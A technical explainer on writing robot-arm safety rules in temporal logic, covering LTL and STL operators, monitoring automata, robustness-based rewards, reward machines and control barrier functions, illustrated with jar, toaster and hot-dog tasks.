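# Temporal-logic safety constraints in learning and planning for robot arms

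## Writing a safety rule for a robot arm in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how things change over time. Ordinary logic can express that a jar has its lid on, while temporal logic can also express that the jar stays on the table until its lid is on. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 as a way to verify programs, and roboticists have since adopted it to specify which motions a robot must avoid and in which order it must do things. A program can check a robot's movements against a rule in this form. In some systems, a program also chooses or corrects the movements so that they obey the rule.

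Such rules suit robot arms because many arms now learn to move by trial and error or from recorded demonstrations, and nobody specifies the path of a learned motion in advance. The designer specifies a result, and the arm may reach it in a way the designer would not have accepted.

### An arm that learns to close a jar

Suppose an arm has to close a jar and carry it to a shelf. Its *state* at any moment consists of its joint angles, how far its gripper is open, and the positions of the jar and lid. An *action* is one small command to the joints. The *policy* is the function that maps what the robot observes to its next action. One run, also called a rollout, produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. In *reinforcement learning*, the designer assigns a number, the *reward*, to each step, such as 1 when the closed jar is on the shelf and 0 otherwise. A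 training algorithm lets the arm try many actions and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

That reward depends only on where the jar and the lid end up. An arm that lifts the open jar, swings it over the floor, sets it on the shelf and then puts the lid on earns the same reward of 1 as an arm that closes the jar first. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the usual practice of scoring robot policies by the share of tasks completed, because a robot can finish its task despite contamination, premature release or steps in the wrong order. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four large pretrained policies on simulated household tasks and found that, depending on the policy, 6 to 21% of successful runs broke the task's safety rule.

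Checking every state, not just the last, catches faults such as collisions, which are visible in the state where they happen. Other faults can't be detected from any single state. When a gripper touches a clean bowl, the camera image may look harmless, but whether the contact is safe depends on whether the gripper touched raw chicken earlier and has been washed since. A rule against this kind of contamination has to be written in a language that can describe sequences of states.

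### Five operators

An LTL formula is built from predicates, such as `lid_on` or `lifted`, which are statements about the robot's state that are true or false at each moment. A program computes them from measurements. In the simulator that Peng and colleagues use, the hinge angle determines whether a jar is closed, and a jar counts as upright while it tilts by no more than 30 degrees. On a real arm, sensors have to supply these values, and a wrong value for `lid_on` makes the safety check give a wrong result even if the formula is correct.

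Engineers combine predicates with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and then with operators that refer to time. Pnueli's LTL describes sequences that never end, which suits a program that should run for ever. A robot's task ends. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, examined the version for finite sequences, LTLf, in 2013, after years in which planning researchers had applied LTL to finite plans with little discussion of what changes. On a run whose steps go from 0 to *last*, the operators have these meanings:

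| Operator | Holds at step *i* when | A rule for an arm |
|---|---|---|
| always, `G φ` | φ holds at every step from *i* to *last* | `G ¬(collision ∨ bad_contact)`: never strike anything |
| eventually, `F φ` | φ holds at some step from *i* to *last* | `G (released → F settled)`: whatever the arm lets go of comes to rest |
| next, `X φ` | step *i*+1 exists and φ holds there | `G (item_inside → X (¬insert U cleared))`: with a plate in the microwave, insert no second one until the first is out |
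| until, `φ U ψ` | ψ holds at some step *j* from *i* to *last*, and φ holds at every step from *i* up to but not including *j* | `G (grasped → (stable_grasp U released))`: hold an object steadily until letting it go |
| weak until, `φ W ψ` | `φ U ψ` holds, or φ holds at every step from *i* to *last* | `on_table W closed`: keep the jar on the table unless and until it is closed |

The weak-until rule comes from Peng and colleagues. The other four rules come from Huang and colleagues, whose benchmark uses them as templates for many tasks.

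A formula can mean something different on a finite run than on an endless one. The microwave rule, strictly read, fails on every run that ends with one plate safely inside, because "next" is false at the last step and strong "until" requires that the plate come out. An engineer who only wants to ban the second plate should use weak "until" and replace `X φ` with `¬X¬φ`, which is true at the last step whatever φ is. De Giacomo and Vardi give another example. On an endless run, `G F at_charger` requires a robot to return to its charger again and again, but on a finite run it requires only that the robot be at the charger at the last step.

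### The jar rule in full

"Do not lift the jar until its lid is on" becomes

`¬lifted W lid_on`

A run can satisfy this formula in two ways. Either the lid goes on at some step *j* and the jar stays down at every step before *j*, or the jar never leaves the table. The jar may already be in the air at step *j*, because "until" constrains only the earlier steps. After step *j* the formula no longer restricts the arm, which could take the lid off again and carry the open jar. An engineer who wants the lid on whenever the jar is up should write `G (lifted → lid_on)`. Every run that satisfies this stricter rule also satisfies the weak until, but the stricter rule forbids carrying the jar after the lid has been removed. Peng and colleagues keep the weak until in their jar tasks and add a second clause, `G intact(jar)`, so that dropping or toppling the jar at any time violates the specification.

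To check the rule, a computer translates it into an *automaton*, a finite set of states with transitions that depend on which predicates are true. The automaton for the jar rule needs three states, and every run starts in *waiting*.

| Current state | Predicates at this step | New state |
|---|---|---|
| waiting | neither `lid_on` nor `lifted` | waiting |
| waiting | `lid_on` | discharged |
| waiting | `lifted` without `lid_on` | violated |
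| discharged | any | discharged |
| violated | any | violated |

Here is the automaton on a run that closes the jar first and on a run that lifts it first:

| Step | Closes first | Automaton | Lifts first | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | open jar on table | waiting | open jar on table | waiting |
| 1 | closed jar on table | discharged | open jar in the air | violated |
| 2 | closed jar in the air | discharged | open jar on shelf | violated |
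| 3 | closed jar on shelf | discharged | closed jar on shelf | violated |

At step 3 the jar, the lid and the shelf look the same in both runs. Only the automaton's state differs.

Replacing weak until with strong until, `¬lifted U lid_on`, leaves the states and transitions unchanged but changes where a run may end. Under weak until, a run may end in *waiting* or *discharged*, but under strong until it must end in *discharged*. An arm that stands still for the whole run ends in *waiting*, so the strong rule classes it as unsafe even though nothing has happened to the jar. Peng and colleagues chose weak until for this reason. The plain-text version of their formulas writes the operator as U, however, so anyone who uses those files with a standard LTLf tool should check which operator the tool applies. A drawback of weak until is that an arm that never moves satisfies the rule on every run.

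A *monitor* is an automaton that runs alongside the robot and reports violations without intervening. It does one table lookup per step. Huang and colleagues note that every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton of this kind, which accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it. Some automata have no equivalent LTLf formula. For example, an automaton can check that a run has an even number of steps, which De Giacomo and Vardi list among the properties that LTLf cannot express.

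Once a plain monitor enters *violated*, it stays there, so it gives the same result whether the arm slips once or twenty times. Huang and colleagues therefore pair each rule with a second formula that describes recovery, for instance a return to a firm grasp followed by a proper release. When the robot recovers, their program resets the monitor to its starting state and continues counting violations.

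### Safety rules and liveness requirements

The jar rule belongs to a class that computer scientists call *safety* properties. The informal idea is that something bad never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, give the exact version, for a property *P* understood as a set of endless sequences of states:

- *P* is a safety property if every sequence outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*.
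- *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that lies in *P*.

In work on monitoring, a *bad prefix* is a beginning of a run after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. In the run that lifts the jar first, steps 0 and 1 form a bad prefix because the arm has already lifted an open jar. `F lid_on` is a liveness property, so it has no bad prefixes. Even if the arm has left the jar open for an hour, it can still close it later.

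Strong until is neither a safety property nor a liveness property, and Alpern and Schneider use it as their example of a mixture. For the jar, `¬lifted U lid_on` is equivalent to `(¬lifted W lid_on) ∧ F lid_on`, which joins a safety rule to a liveness requirement. They prove that every property *P* can be split this way. The safety part, *S*, is the smallest safety property that contains *P*, and the liveness part, *L*, contains *P* and everything outside *S*. The sequences in both *S* and *L* are exactly those in *P*. *L* is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in *L*, since either it has a continuation in *P* or all its continuations lie outside *S*.

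Separating the safety and liveness parts is useful for a robot because they are enforced in different ways. A program can enforce the safety part, `¬lifted W lid_on`, by blocking the lift until the lid is on. Blocking actions can't make the arm put the lid on, so the liveness part has to come from the reward or plan that drives the arm towards its task.

The distinction between safety and liveness is less clear on finite runs. Every run ends, and an "eventually" that is still unmet at the end is false, which is why De Giacomo and Vardi consider the word "liveness" not fully appropriate there. In practice, an arm still breaks a safety rule at a definite step, whereas it fails an "eventually" only because time ran out. Peng and colleagues publish only rules built from "always" and weak until, so that their monitor can mark the exact step of each violation. Adding a deadline turns an "eventually"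 requirement into a safety rule. For example, "the lid is on within ten seconds" is a safety rule because nothing can repair the failure after ten seconds. Such a deadline also makes an idle arm unsafe again, which is intended here.

### Giving the learner a memory

Standard reinforcement learning assumes the *Markov property*, which means that the current state contains all the information needed to predict the next state and the reward. Temporal rules break this assumption. At step 3 of the two jar runs, the physical states are identical, but only one run has broken the rule and should be penalized. A function of the physical state alone therefore cannot assign the penalty correctly.

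The remedy is a *product state*, which pairs the robot's physical state with the automaton's current state. Step 3 then becomes (closed jar on shelf, discharged) in one run and (closed jar on shelf, violated) in the other. Peng and colleagues note that the safety signal is Markovian on these pairs. For a controller that has to satisfy a timed rule, *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) similarly supplements the physical state with a record of progress, such as which parts of the formula the robot has already satisfied.

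The pairing matters for choosing actions as well as for assigning penalties. In the raw-chicken example, an automaton with states for *clean* and *contaminated* supplies the one fact missing from the camera image. A policy that receives both the image and the automaton state can learn to reach for the bowl when the state is *clean* and for the sponge when it is *contaminated*, but with only the current image it has to treat the two cases alike.

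Memory of this kind multiplies the number of states. In Peng and colleagues' jar specification, one clause has three automaton states and another, `G intact(jar)`, has two, so each physical state has up to six versions. Ten rules with three automaton states each would give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, although a robot may never reach most of them.

### Rules with numbers: signal temporal logic

LTL treats a near miss and a path far from any obstacle alike, since `collision` is false in both. It also measures time in steps rather than seconds. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) addresses both limits. Maler and Ničković introduced it in 2004 by adding numerical predicates to metric temporal logic, an existing logic with time bounds, to check signals from systems that mix analogue and digital parts. In their example, a signal must fall below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and stay there for at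 least 300. A rule for an arm could similarly require a cup to stop moving within two seconds of its release and then stay still for one second.

An STL predicate compares a measured quantity with a threshold, and STL operators can carry a time interval. For example, `F[0,10] lid_on` means the lid is on at some moment in the next ten seconds. Because the predicates are numerical, an engineer can also compute the *robustness* of a trajectory, the amount by which it satisfies a formula (positive) or violates it (negative). *Towards a Theory of Robust Quantitative Semantics for Signal Temporal Logic* (Jeannin, Chen and colleagues) credits the modern form of this idea to Fainekos and Pappas and to Donzé and Maler. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the rules for calculating robustness. The robustness of a predicate is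 the signed distance of the measured quantity from the threshold. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the minimum, "always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" takes the maximum over time.

Consider the rule "always stay more than 5 cm from the glass", and an arm that passes the glass at distances of 12, 8 and 3 cm. The margins are 12 − 5 = 7, 8 − 5 = 3 and 3 − 5 = −2. "Always" takes the smallest:

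min(7, 3, −2) = −2 cm

The arm broke the rule by 2 cm at its worst moment. If the rule had been "eventually be more than 5 cm from the glass", the same run would have had a robustness of max(7, 3, −2) = 7 cm. At a distance of exactly 5 cm, the robustness is zero, which does not determine whether the predicate is true. Tumova and colleagues count a predicate at its threshold as true, while Yüksel and Aksaray count it as false.

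For "until", the calculation checks every moment at which the second condition could replace the first. Suppose the jar rule requires the jar to stay less than 10 mm above the table until the lid is less than 2 mm from its closed position.

| Step | Height of jar | Gap at lid | Margin for "down" | Margin for "lid on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 mm | 100 mm | 10 | −98 |
| 1 | 4 mm | 30 mm | 6 | −28 |
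| 2 | 0 mm | 1 mm | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 200 mm | 1 mm | −190 | 1 |

The score for each step is the smaller of the lid's margin at that step and the worst "down" margin up to and including that step. The four scores are −98, −28, 1 and −190, and strong until takes the highest, 1. Weak until also allows the jar to stay down throughout, which scores −190 here, and takes the larger of the two results, which is again 1. The run satisfies the rule with a robustness of only 1 mm because the lid is barely seated. An arm that leaves the open jar untouched, with the gap at 100 mm, scores −98 under strong until and 10 under weak until, which illustrates the earlier point about idle robots.

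Robustness gives a learning algorithm a value to increase, but it is a coarse measure. Distances of 3, 3 and 3 cm from the glass score −2, and so do distances of 12, 8 and 3 cm, so an arm that improves everywhere except at its worst moment gets no higher score. A formula that mixes millimetres with degrees or newtons takes minima over quantities that are not comparable until an engineer chooses a scale for each. The score also covers only the moments when the robot took a measurement, and the arm may have come closer to the glass in between. Tumova and colleagues note that verifying a system against an LTL formula and constructing a system that satisfies it are generally decidable problems, meaning that some algorithm always settles them, but that the same problems are generally undecidable for STL.

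### Where a rule can act

After writing a formula, an engineer has to decide where to use it. The formula can go into the reward, as it did for a Baxter robot that learned from the robustness of a rule in truncated LTL, a variant of the logic for finite runs. It can also constrain training separately from the reward, usually through a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the policy maximises reward subject to a cap on a separate cost. A planner can search for a complete motion that satisfies the formula before the arm moves. A program can also change the policy's individual actions before they reach the motors, as Yüksel and Aksaray do when they shift a pretrained model's choices towards actions from which the robot can still satisfy its rule. Finally, a monitor can score the finished policy without changing its behaviour.

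What can be guaranteed about the arm depends on whether the rule is used to shape the reward or to correct the arm's actions. A reward discourages violations during training but does not rule them out afterwards. Correcting actions can keep the arm within the rule in every run, provided that the program correctly predicts what each action will do. For example, the guarantee that Yüksel and Aksaray prove covers deterministic systems with known dynamics, and an arm pushing a half-full jar across a table only approximates such a system.

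## A Baxter robot that learns from the rule as its reward

Robustness gives every run a number that a learning algorithm can use as its reward. In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) tried this on a simulated arm and then on Baxter, a two-armed research robot, which learned to put a slice of bread into a toaster. They wanted to avoid rewards that a robot can collect without doing what the designer meant. They repeat the example of a cleaning robot that earns a reward for each mess it clears up and so learns to make a mess first.

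### Truncated LTL

Li and colleagues wrote their rules in a new language, truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL). Its predicates compare a number with a threshold, as in STL, and its formulas apply to runs of any finite length, as in LTLf. The researchers rejected STL because, as they define it, every temporal operator needs a time bound. To have a robot put a beer in the fridge, a designer would have to fix how long opening the door may take, and a bad guess could rule out motions that the robot can perform. LTLf needs no time bounds but does not define robustness. The distinction between TLTL and STL has since narrowed. Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use STL without time bounds.

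A program computes TLTL robustness recursively, scoring the smallest parts of a formula first. The rules for predicates, "not", "and", "always", "eventually" and "until" are those of STL. The others are:

| Formula | Robustness at step *t* |
|---|---|
| `φ ∨ ψ` | the larger of the scores of φ and ψ |
| `φ → ψ` | the larger of −(score of φ) and the score of ψ |
| `X φ` | the score of φ at step *t*+1 |
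| `φ T ψ` ("then") | the maximum, over steps *j* from *t* on, of min(score of ψ at *j*, best score of φ before *j*) |

"Then" is scored like "until", except that it uses the best earlier score of φ instead of the worst, because φ needs to hold only once before ψ rather than at every step.

### The returns of two short runs

Suppose an arm must end within 0.2 units of a goal and always stay more than 0.5 units from the centre of an obstacle:

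`F G (d_goal < 0.2) ∧ G (d_obstacle > 0.5)`

Li and colleagues used this rule with two obstacles. On a finite run, "eventually always" depends only on the last step, so the first clause scores 0.2 minus the final distance to the goal. The example here has one obstacle, halfway along the straight line from start to goal. One run goes around it and the other goes through it.

| Step | Detour: to goal | Detour: to obstacle | Straight: to goal | Straight: to obstacle |
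|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The return of each run is its robustness:

- Detour: min(0.2 − 0.1, 0.9 − 0.5) = min(0.1, 0.4) = 0.1
- Straight: min(0.2 − 0.0, 0.3 − 0.5) = min(0.2, −0.2) = −0.2

The detour satisfies the rule and gets a higher reward than the straight run, although the straight run ends closer to the goal. A hand-written reward of −c₁·d_goal + c₂·d_obstacle at each step ranks the two runs correctly only with some weights. With both weights at 1, the detour totals −0.9 and the straight run −1.2. With c₂ at 0.5, the detour totals −2.85 and the straight run, which goes through the obstacle, scores higher at −2.55.

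Robustness can also rank runs badly. When a formula joins a safety rule to a goal, a run with a small collision can score higher than a safe run that doesn't finish the task. For example, an arm that follows the detour but stops at its step-2 position, 0.9 from the goal, scores 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. This is lower than the straight run's score, even though the arm touched nothing.

### From returns to a policy

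The arm learned with a version of relative entropy policy search (REPS) that scores whole runs. At each update, the arm performs a batch of runs under its current policy. REPS weights each run in proportion to exp(R/η), where R is the run's return, and refits the policy to the weighted runs. It computes η from a cap on how far one update may move the distribution of runs. With η at 0.1, the detour above would have exp(0.3/0.1) ≈ 20 times the weight of the straight run.

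At step *t*, the policy draws an action from a normal distribution with mean K_t·s_t + k_t, where s_t is the state. Training adjusts the offsets k_t and the distribution's spread, which provides exploration, but leaves the gains K_t fixed. Because each step has its own offset, the policy can learn to open the gripper at about step 70 without any record of whether the arm has reached its target. It relies more on timing than on events, so a delayed arm might let go too early. The product state described earlier would provide the missing record of the arm's progress.

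### The simulated arm

The simulated arm had three joints and moved in a plane. In the first task, it had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In the second, it had to visit three goals in a fixed order, without revisiting any, while avoiding three obstacles. Li and colleagues compared robustness with two hand-written rewards, one discrete and one continuous. For the first task, the discrete reward gave 5 at the goal, −2 inside an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. The continuous reward was a weighted sum of distances like the one above, with weights chosen by grid search. For the second task, both hand-written rewards also needed a separate record of the goals already visited.

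Training took 200 updates for the first task and 500 for the second. According to the version that Li and colleagues published in 2017, each update used 20 runs, for totals of 4,000 and 10,000. They repeated each comparison with four random seeds. On the first task, the tuned continuous reward did about as well as robustness. On the second, robustness did much better than the other rewards, and the arm learned nothing useful from the discrete reward because it received that reward too rarely. However, the comparison used the average robustness of the resulting runs, the same quantity that one of the methods was trained on. Counting the runs that satisfied each rule would have been a more neutral test.

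### The toaster

For Baxter, the rule had four clauses:

`G ¬(table ∨ toaster) ∧ F slot ∧ (closed U slot) ∧ G (slot → X G open)`

The formula requires the gripper never to enter the regions of the table and the toaster, to reach the slot at some point, to stay closed until then and to stay open from the next step on. It doesn't include the bread, and the team did not track the bread. Baxter's state had 21 numbers, covering seven joint angles, seven joint velocities, the gripper's pose and how far it was open. Actions set the joint velocities and the desired gripper opening 20 times a second. Motion-capture cameras supplied the gripper's pose.

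Training took 80 updates with 10 runs each, and a run lasted about six seconds, so the arm moved for roughly 80 minutes in total. The hand-written reward used for comparison penalised distance from the slot, closeness to the toaster and a wrong gripper opening, with three weights that the team tuned by hand. It switched the desired opening once the gripper came within 3 cm of the slot. In ten test trials with each policy, the one trained on robustness succeeded every time, while the one trained on the hand-written reward never learned when to open the gripper.

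Ten successes are encouraging but few, because a policy that fails one run in five would still succeed ten times in a row about 11% of the time. The failure of the other reward shows how hard it is to tune weights on a physical robot, where Li and colleagues concede that an exhaustive search is infeasible. Other weights might have worked. The successful policy also made the arm quiver slightly, because no clause limited the effort in its joints.

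Deriving the reward automatically also avoids copying errors like the one in the 2016 text, which prints the table-and-toaster clause with a maximum where the logic's rules give a minimum. With the maximum, a gripper inside the toaster would get a positive score on that clause as long as it was clear of the table. The 2017 version omits the expression.

### What the reward leaves open

The robustness value is calculated only when the run is over. REPS then applies one weight to all 100 steps, so if a run has 99 good movements and one bad one, they all get the same weight. Robustness is harder to use with algorithms that estimate the value of individual states, because it depends on the history of the run and breaks the Markov property. Designers can restore the property by adding past states to the current one, but Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*,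 call this intractable for rules that span long periods.

The coarseness of the minimum, described earlier, also affects the reward. Li and colleagues consider this partly a strength, since the arm works on whatever is currently limiting its score. But Baxter's gripper opening ran from 0 to 100 while positions varied by fractions of a metre, so an opening that was wrong by 40 would have outweighed any error in position. The team had to rescale the gripper's scores by hand, which brings back some of the tuning the formula was supposed to remove.

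Nothing stops the arm from breaking the rule while it learns. For Baxter's training, the team removed the toaster and let the gripper pass through the space where it had stood, with a penalty that grew the deeper the gripper went. The table stayed, and hitting it ended the run. The team found that passable obstacles helped learning more than restarting at every contact. This works for a toaster, which an engineer can remove, but not for a person standing beside the arm. In later work on two robots that cook hot dogs, Li and Belta combined an automaton-guided reward with control barrier functions, which correct unsafe actions.

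If the measurements were right, a positive score proves that a finished run obeyed the rule, but not that the next run will. Training maximises the average score, so it can favour a policy that breaks the rule over one that never does. A policy that scores 2 on half its runs and −1 on the rest breaks the rule half the time, but its average of 0.5 is higher than that of a policy that always obeys the rule and scores 0.3. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore maximise the probability of satisfying the rule instead.

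### Smoothing the minimum

One reply keeps robustness but replaces its sharp minimum and maximum with smooth versions. Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, use

min(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ −(1/β) log Σ exp(−βxᵢ)

and the mirror image for the maximum. The straight run above had obstacle margins of 0.5, −0.2, −0.1 and 0.5. Its exact minimum is −0.2, and with β = 9, the value in one of their experiments, the smoothed one is −0.24. If the arm raises its third margin from −0.1 to 0.5, the exact minimum doesn't change, but the smoothed one rises to −0.20. Progress away from the worst moment now earns something, and an algorithm can follow the gradient.

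Smoothing adds an error of up to log(n)/β for each minimum or maximum over n terms. A smoothed "eventually" over 200 steps with β = 9 can come out 0.59 too high, so a run with a small positive score may still have broken the rule. A larger β shrinks the error but brings back the sharp corners. On a simulated vehicle, the smoothed method matched REPS with exact robustness on a task with one goal. On a task with three goals in order, it learned faster and ended with a better policy. The vehicle, too, could drive through obstacles during training.

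### Scoring a run before it ends

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2019), in *Structured Reward Functions using STL*, address the delay. They compute robustness on the part of the run seen so far and turn it into local rewards, which any learning algorithm can use. How informative this partial score is depends on the rule. For example, if the rule is "always stay more than 5 cm from the glass" and the margins so far are 7 and 3 cm, the final robustness cannot exceed 3 cm, but it could still fall to any lower value. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, work with such upper and lower bounds. They advise against rewarding partial scores of rules that span a whole episode, because these scores provide little information until the episode ends. They use short formulas over a sliding window instead.

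A year after that proposal, Kapoor and colleagues, including Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, reported that robustness rewards scale poorly to complex tasks and make the learned policy vary widely with the samples. They used robustness to plan actions instead of as a reward. Their program learns to predict the robot's movements, searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted run has the highest robustness, executes the first action, and searches again. A simulated Fetch arm reached its target in every test with this method, but the formula only required it to eventually reach the goal and had no safety clause.

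### Reward machines

A *reward machine* keeps track of what has happened so far but doesn't measure the margin by which the robot meets or breaks the rule. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as an automaton that also issues rewards. In its simple form, each transition has a number, which the robot receives as its reward when the transition occurs. In the paper's example, a robot in an office earns 1 for delivering coffee, but if it steps on a decoration, the run ends with no reward. *LTL and Beyond* (2019) shows how to translate LTL and other formal languages into such machines automatically.

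A reward machine for the toaster task could start in *carrying*. Entering the table or toaster region, or opening the gripper early, would end the run with a reward of 0. Reaching the slot would move the machine to *releasing*, where opening the gripper would give a reward of 1. The reward is Markovian over product states, so standard algorithms apply. Because the machine is known, a program can also reuse each recorded movement by calculating the reward it would have received in every other machine state. However, a machine that gives a reward only at the end is still as sparse as the discrete reward that failed on the simulated arm. The machine also doesn't block any actions, so a robot has to trigger a transition to learn that it ends the run.

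### The line in 2026

Bozkurt and colleagues build reward machines from STL, including its time limits. Each machine has a clock, and whenever the arm incurs a new deadline, the machine adds it to a list and starts timing it. Transitions near a threshold are graded rather than all-or-nothing, which brings some of the margin back into the reward. They tested the method on a cart-pole, three simulated arms and a simulated hand. Each had to move a point to one side and then to the other without leaving a safe interval, and in the harder version also return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. The baselines learned from robustness at every step, with up to 500 past observations or a recurrent network as memory. On the easier version, the new method satisfied the rule more often than the baselines on every system except the Fetch arm, where the baselines were competitive. Adding the time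 limit sharply reduced the baselines' performance, while the reward machines still reached optimal or nearly optimal satisfaction rates.

Bozkurt and colleagues also prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies its rule with probability 1. But a return of 1 requires full reward at every step, and a policy gets no reward for an "eventually" clause until the robot has met it. So no policy can achieve a return of 1 on a rule that takes the arm several steps to fulfil, and the evidence for the learned policies is their performance in simulation.

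Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, drop robustness from the reward. They construct a tube, a region that moves and changes size over time, such that any run that stays inside it satisfies the formula. At each step the reward is the tube's radius minus the robot's distance from its centre, so the learner needs only the current state and the time. Satisfaction is guaranteed only for runs that never leave the tube, and the reward encourages the robot to stay inside but does not ensure it. Designing the tube also commits the robot to one way of meeting the rule before learning starts. They tested the method on a wheeled robot, a cart-pole and a spacecraft, while Gómez Ruiz and colleagues tested theirs on a grid world, a cart-pole and highway driving. None of the three 2026 papers reports a trial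 on a physical arm.

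## Two robots that cook hot dogs with unsafe motions corrected

In *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*, Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019) supplemented the reward with a program that checks every action and corrects unsafe ones before the robot moves. In their experiment, a seven-joint Jaco arm grilled a sausage, put it in a bun and added ketchup. Baxter, the robot from the toaster experiment, served the hot dog when a customer's plate appeared.

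### The recipe as a formula

The team wrote both tasks in truncated LTL. The Jaco arm has to turn on the grill, put the sausage on it, return to its rest position, wait five minutes, move the sausage to the bun, apply ketchup, turn off the grill and return to rest. Baxter must eventually serve a hot dog, but only when one is ready and a customer is there to receive it.

Li and colleagues assembled these long formulas from templates. One template describes grasping: reach the object with the gripper open, close the gripper, and don't close it before then. For the sausage, this becomes

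`F ready ∧ F closed ∧ (¬closed U ready)`

where `ready` means that the hand is at the sausage and the gripper is open.

They then add a *knowledge base*, a set of statements that must hold whatever the task is. Two of its entries are

`G ¬(open ∧ closed) ∧ G in_region`

The first is a fact about grippers, and the second is a safety rule that keeps the hand inside a permitted region. Before any training, a program checks whether the task and the knowledge base can both be true. A recipe that had one gripper pick up the ketchup while still holding the sausage would fail this check within moments, instead of after hours of training.

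The program then translates the combined formula into an automaton. For the grasp, the transitions that change its state are:

| From | To | Condition (the *guard*) |
|---|---|---|
| reaching | closing | `ready ∧ in_region` |
| reaching | trap | `closed ∨ ¬in_region` |
| closing | done | `closed ∧ in_region` |
| closing | trap | `¬in_region` |

A *trap state* is one from which the automaton can never reach *done*, like *violated* in the monitor for the jar. The knowledge base also removes a direct transition from *reaching* to *done* that would require the gripper to be open and closed at once.

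### A reward after every movement

In the toaster experiment, Baxter received one score per run, but here the program computes a reward after every movement. It calculates the robustness of the guard on each transition out of the current automaton state, except those that lead to the trap. The highest value is the reward, so the arm learns to pursue the transition whose guard is closest to being satisfied.

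Suppose the hand counts as being at the sausage when it is within 2 cm, and the gripper, measured from 0 (fully open) to 1 (fully closed), counts as open below 0.2. The gripper is fully open and the hand is 15 cm inside the permitted region. If the hand moves from 30 cm to 25 cm from the sausage, the reward in metres is

min(0.02 − 0.25, 0.2 − 0, 0.15) = −0.23

The arm would have earned −0.28 by staying where it was, so the reward at each step signals that it is moving the right way. When the hand arrives, the automaton enters the *closing* state, and the reward then depends on how far the gripper has closed.

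The grasping task has only one useful transition out of the *reaching* state. In the team's navigation example, a robot must visit region A or region B before region C. Its reward comes from the nearer of A and B, because that region's guard has the higher robustness.

Some guards depend on things the robot can't influence, such as a customer arriving. The program filters these predicates out of the reward. If no predicates remain, the reward is minus the size of the action, which teaches Baxter to keep still while it waits.

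This kind of reward is short-sighted because it depends only on the next transition. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may work less well on automata with loops, where moving towards the next state does not always bring the robot closer to the end. They suggest instead basing rewards on a *potential*, a value assigned to each state.

### Constraints from the trap transitions

The safety constraints come from the transitions into the trap. In *reaching*, the guard on the trap transition is `closed ∨ ¬in_region`, so both parts have to stay false. The program turns each part into a *control barrier function* h, which is positive while the robot is on the safe side. For the region, h is the distance from the hand to the nearest boundary. For the gripper, h is 0.8 minus the gripper's position, if the gripper counts as closed above 0.8. Once the automaton enters *closing*, only the constraint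 on the region remains.

A rule that h must be positive at the next step would let the arm rush towards the boundary and brake at the last moment. The barrier condition is stricter:

h(next) ≥ (1 − a) · h(now), with a between 0 and 1

Rearranged, it limits the loss of clearance:

h(now) − h(next) ≤ a · h(now)

In one step, the arm may use up at most the fraction a of the clearance it has left. Applying the condition t times gives

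h(t) ≥ (1 − a)ᵗ · h(0)

If the arm starts with h(0) above zero and a is less than 1, the right-hand side is positive at every step, so the arm never reaches the boundary.

To enforce the condition, the program has to predict where an action will take the robot. Let s be the position of the hand and gripper, u the action chosen by the policy and c the correction. The team uses the linear model

s(next) = W₁ · s + W₂ · (u + c)

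where W₁ and W₂ are constant matrices. At each step, the program solves

minimise ‖c‖² subject to h(s(next)) ≥ (1 − a) · h(s) for every active barrier, with c inside its limits

If the learned action already meets the condition, the smallest correction is zero and the robot does what the policy chose.

For example, let a be 0.2, and suppose the hand is 10 cm from a flat boundary when the policy requests a movement of 5 cm straight towards it. The new clearance must be at least 0.8 × 10 = 8 cm, so the hand may approach by only 2 cm, and the correction is 3 cm in the opposite direction. If the policy had also requested 4 cm of movement along the boundary, the correction would leave that part unchanged. With 8 cm of clearance, the limit falls to 1.6 cm at the next step, and to 1.28 cm at the one after. An arm that keeps pushing towards the boundary slows down as it gets closer, and after ten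 steps it still has 1.1 cm of clearance.

In this model, a valid correction exists whenever the boundary is stationary and the arm can stop within one step, because standing still leaves h unchanged. The limits on the correction c must also be wide enough to cancel the learned action. *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions* (Li and Belta, 2019), which describes an earlier version of the method for a mobile robot, recommends wide limits for this reason. If the boundary moves, like the edge of a zone around someone's hand, it could advance faster than the arm can retreat, so a valid correction may not exist.

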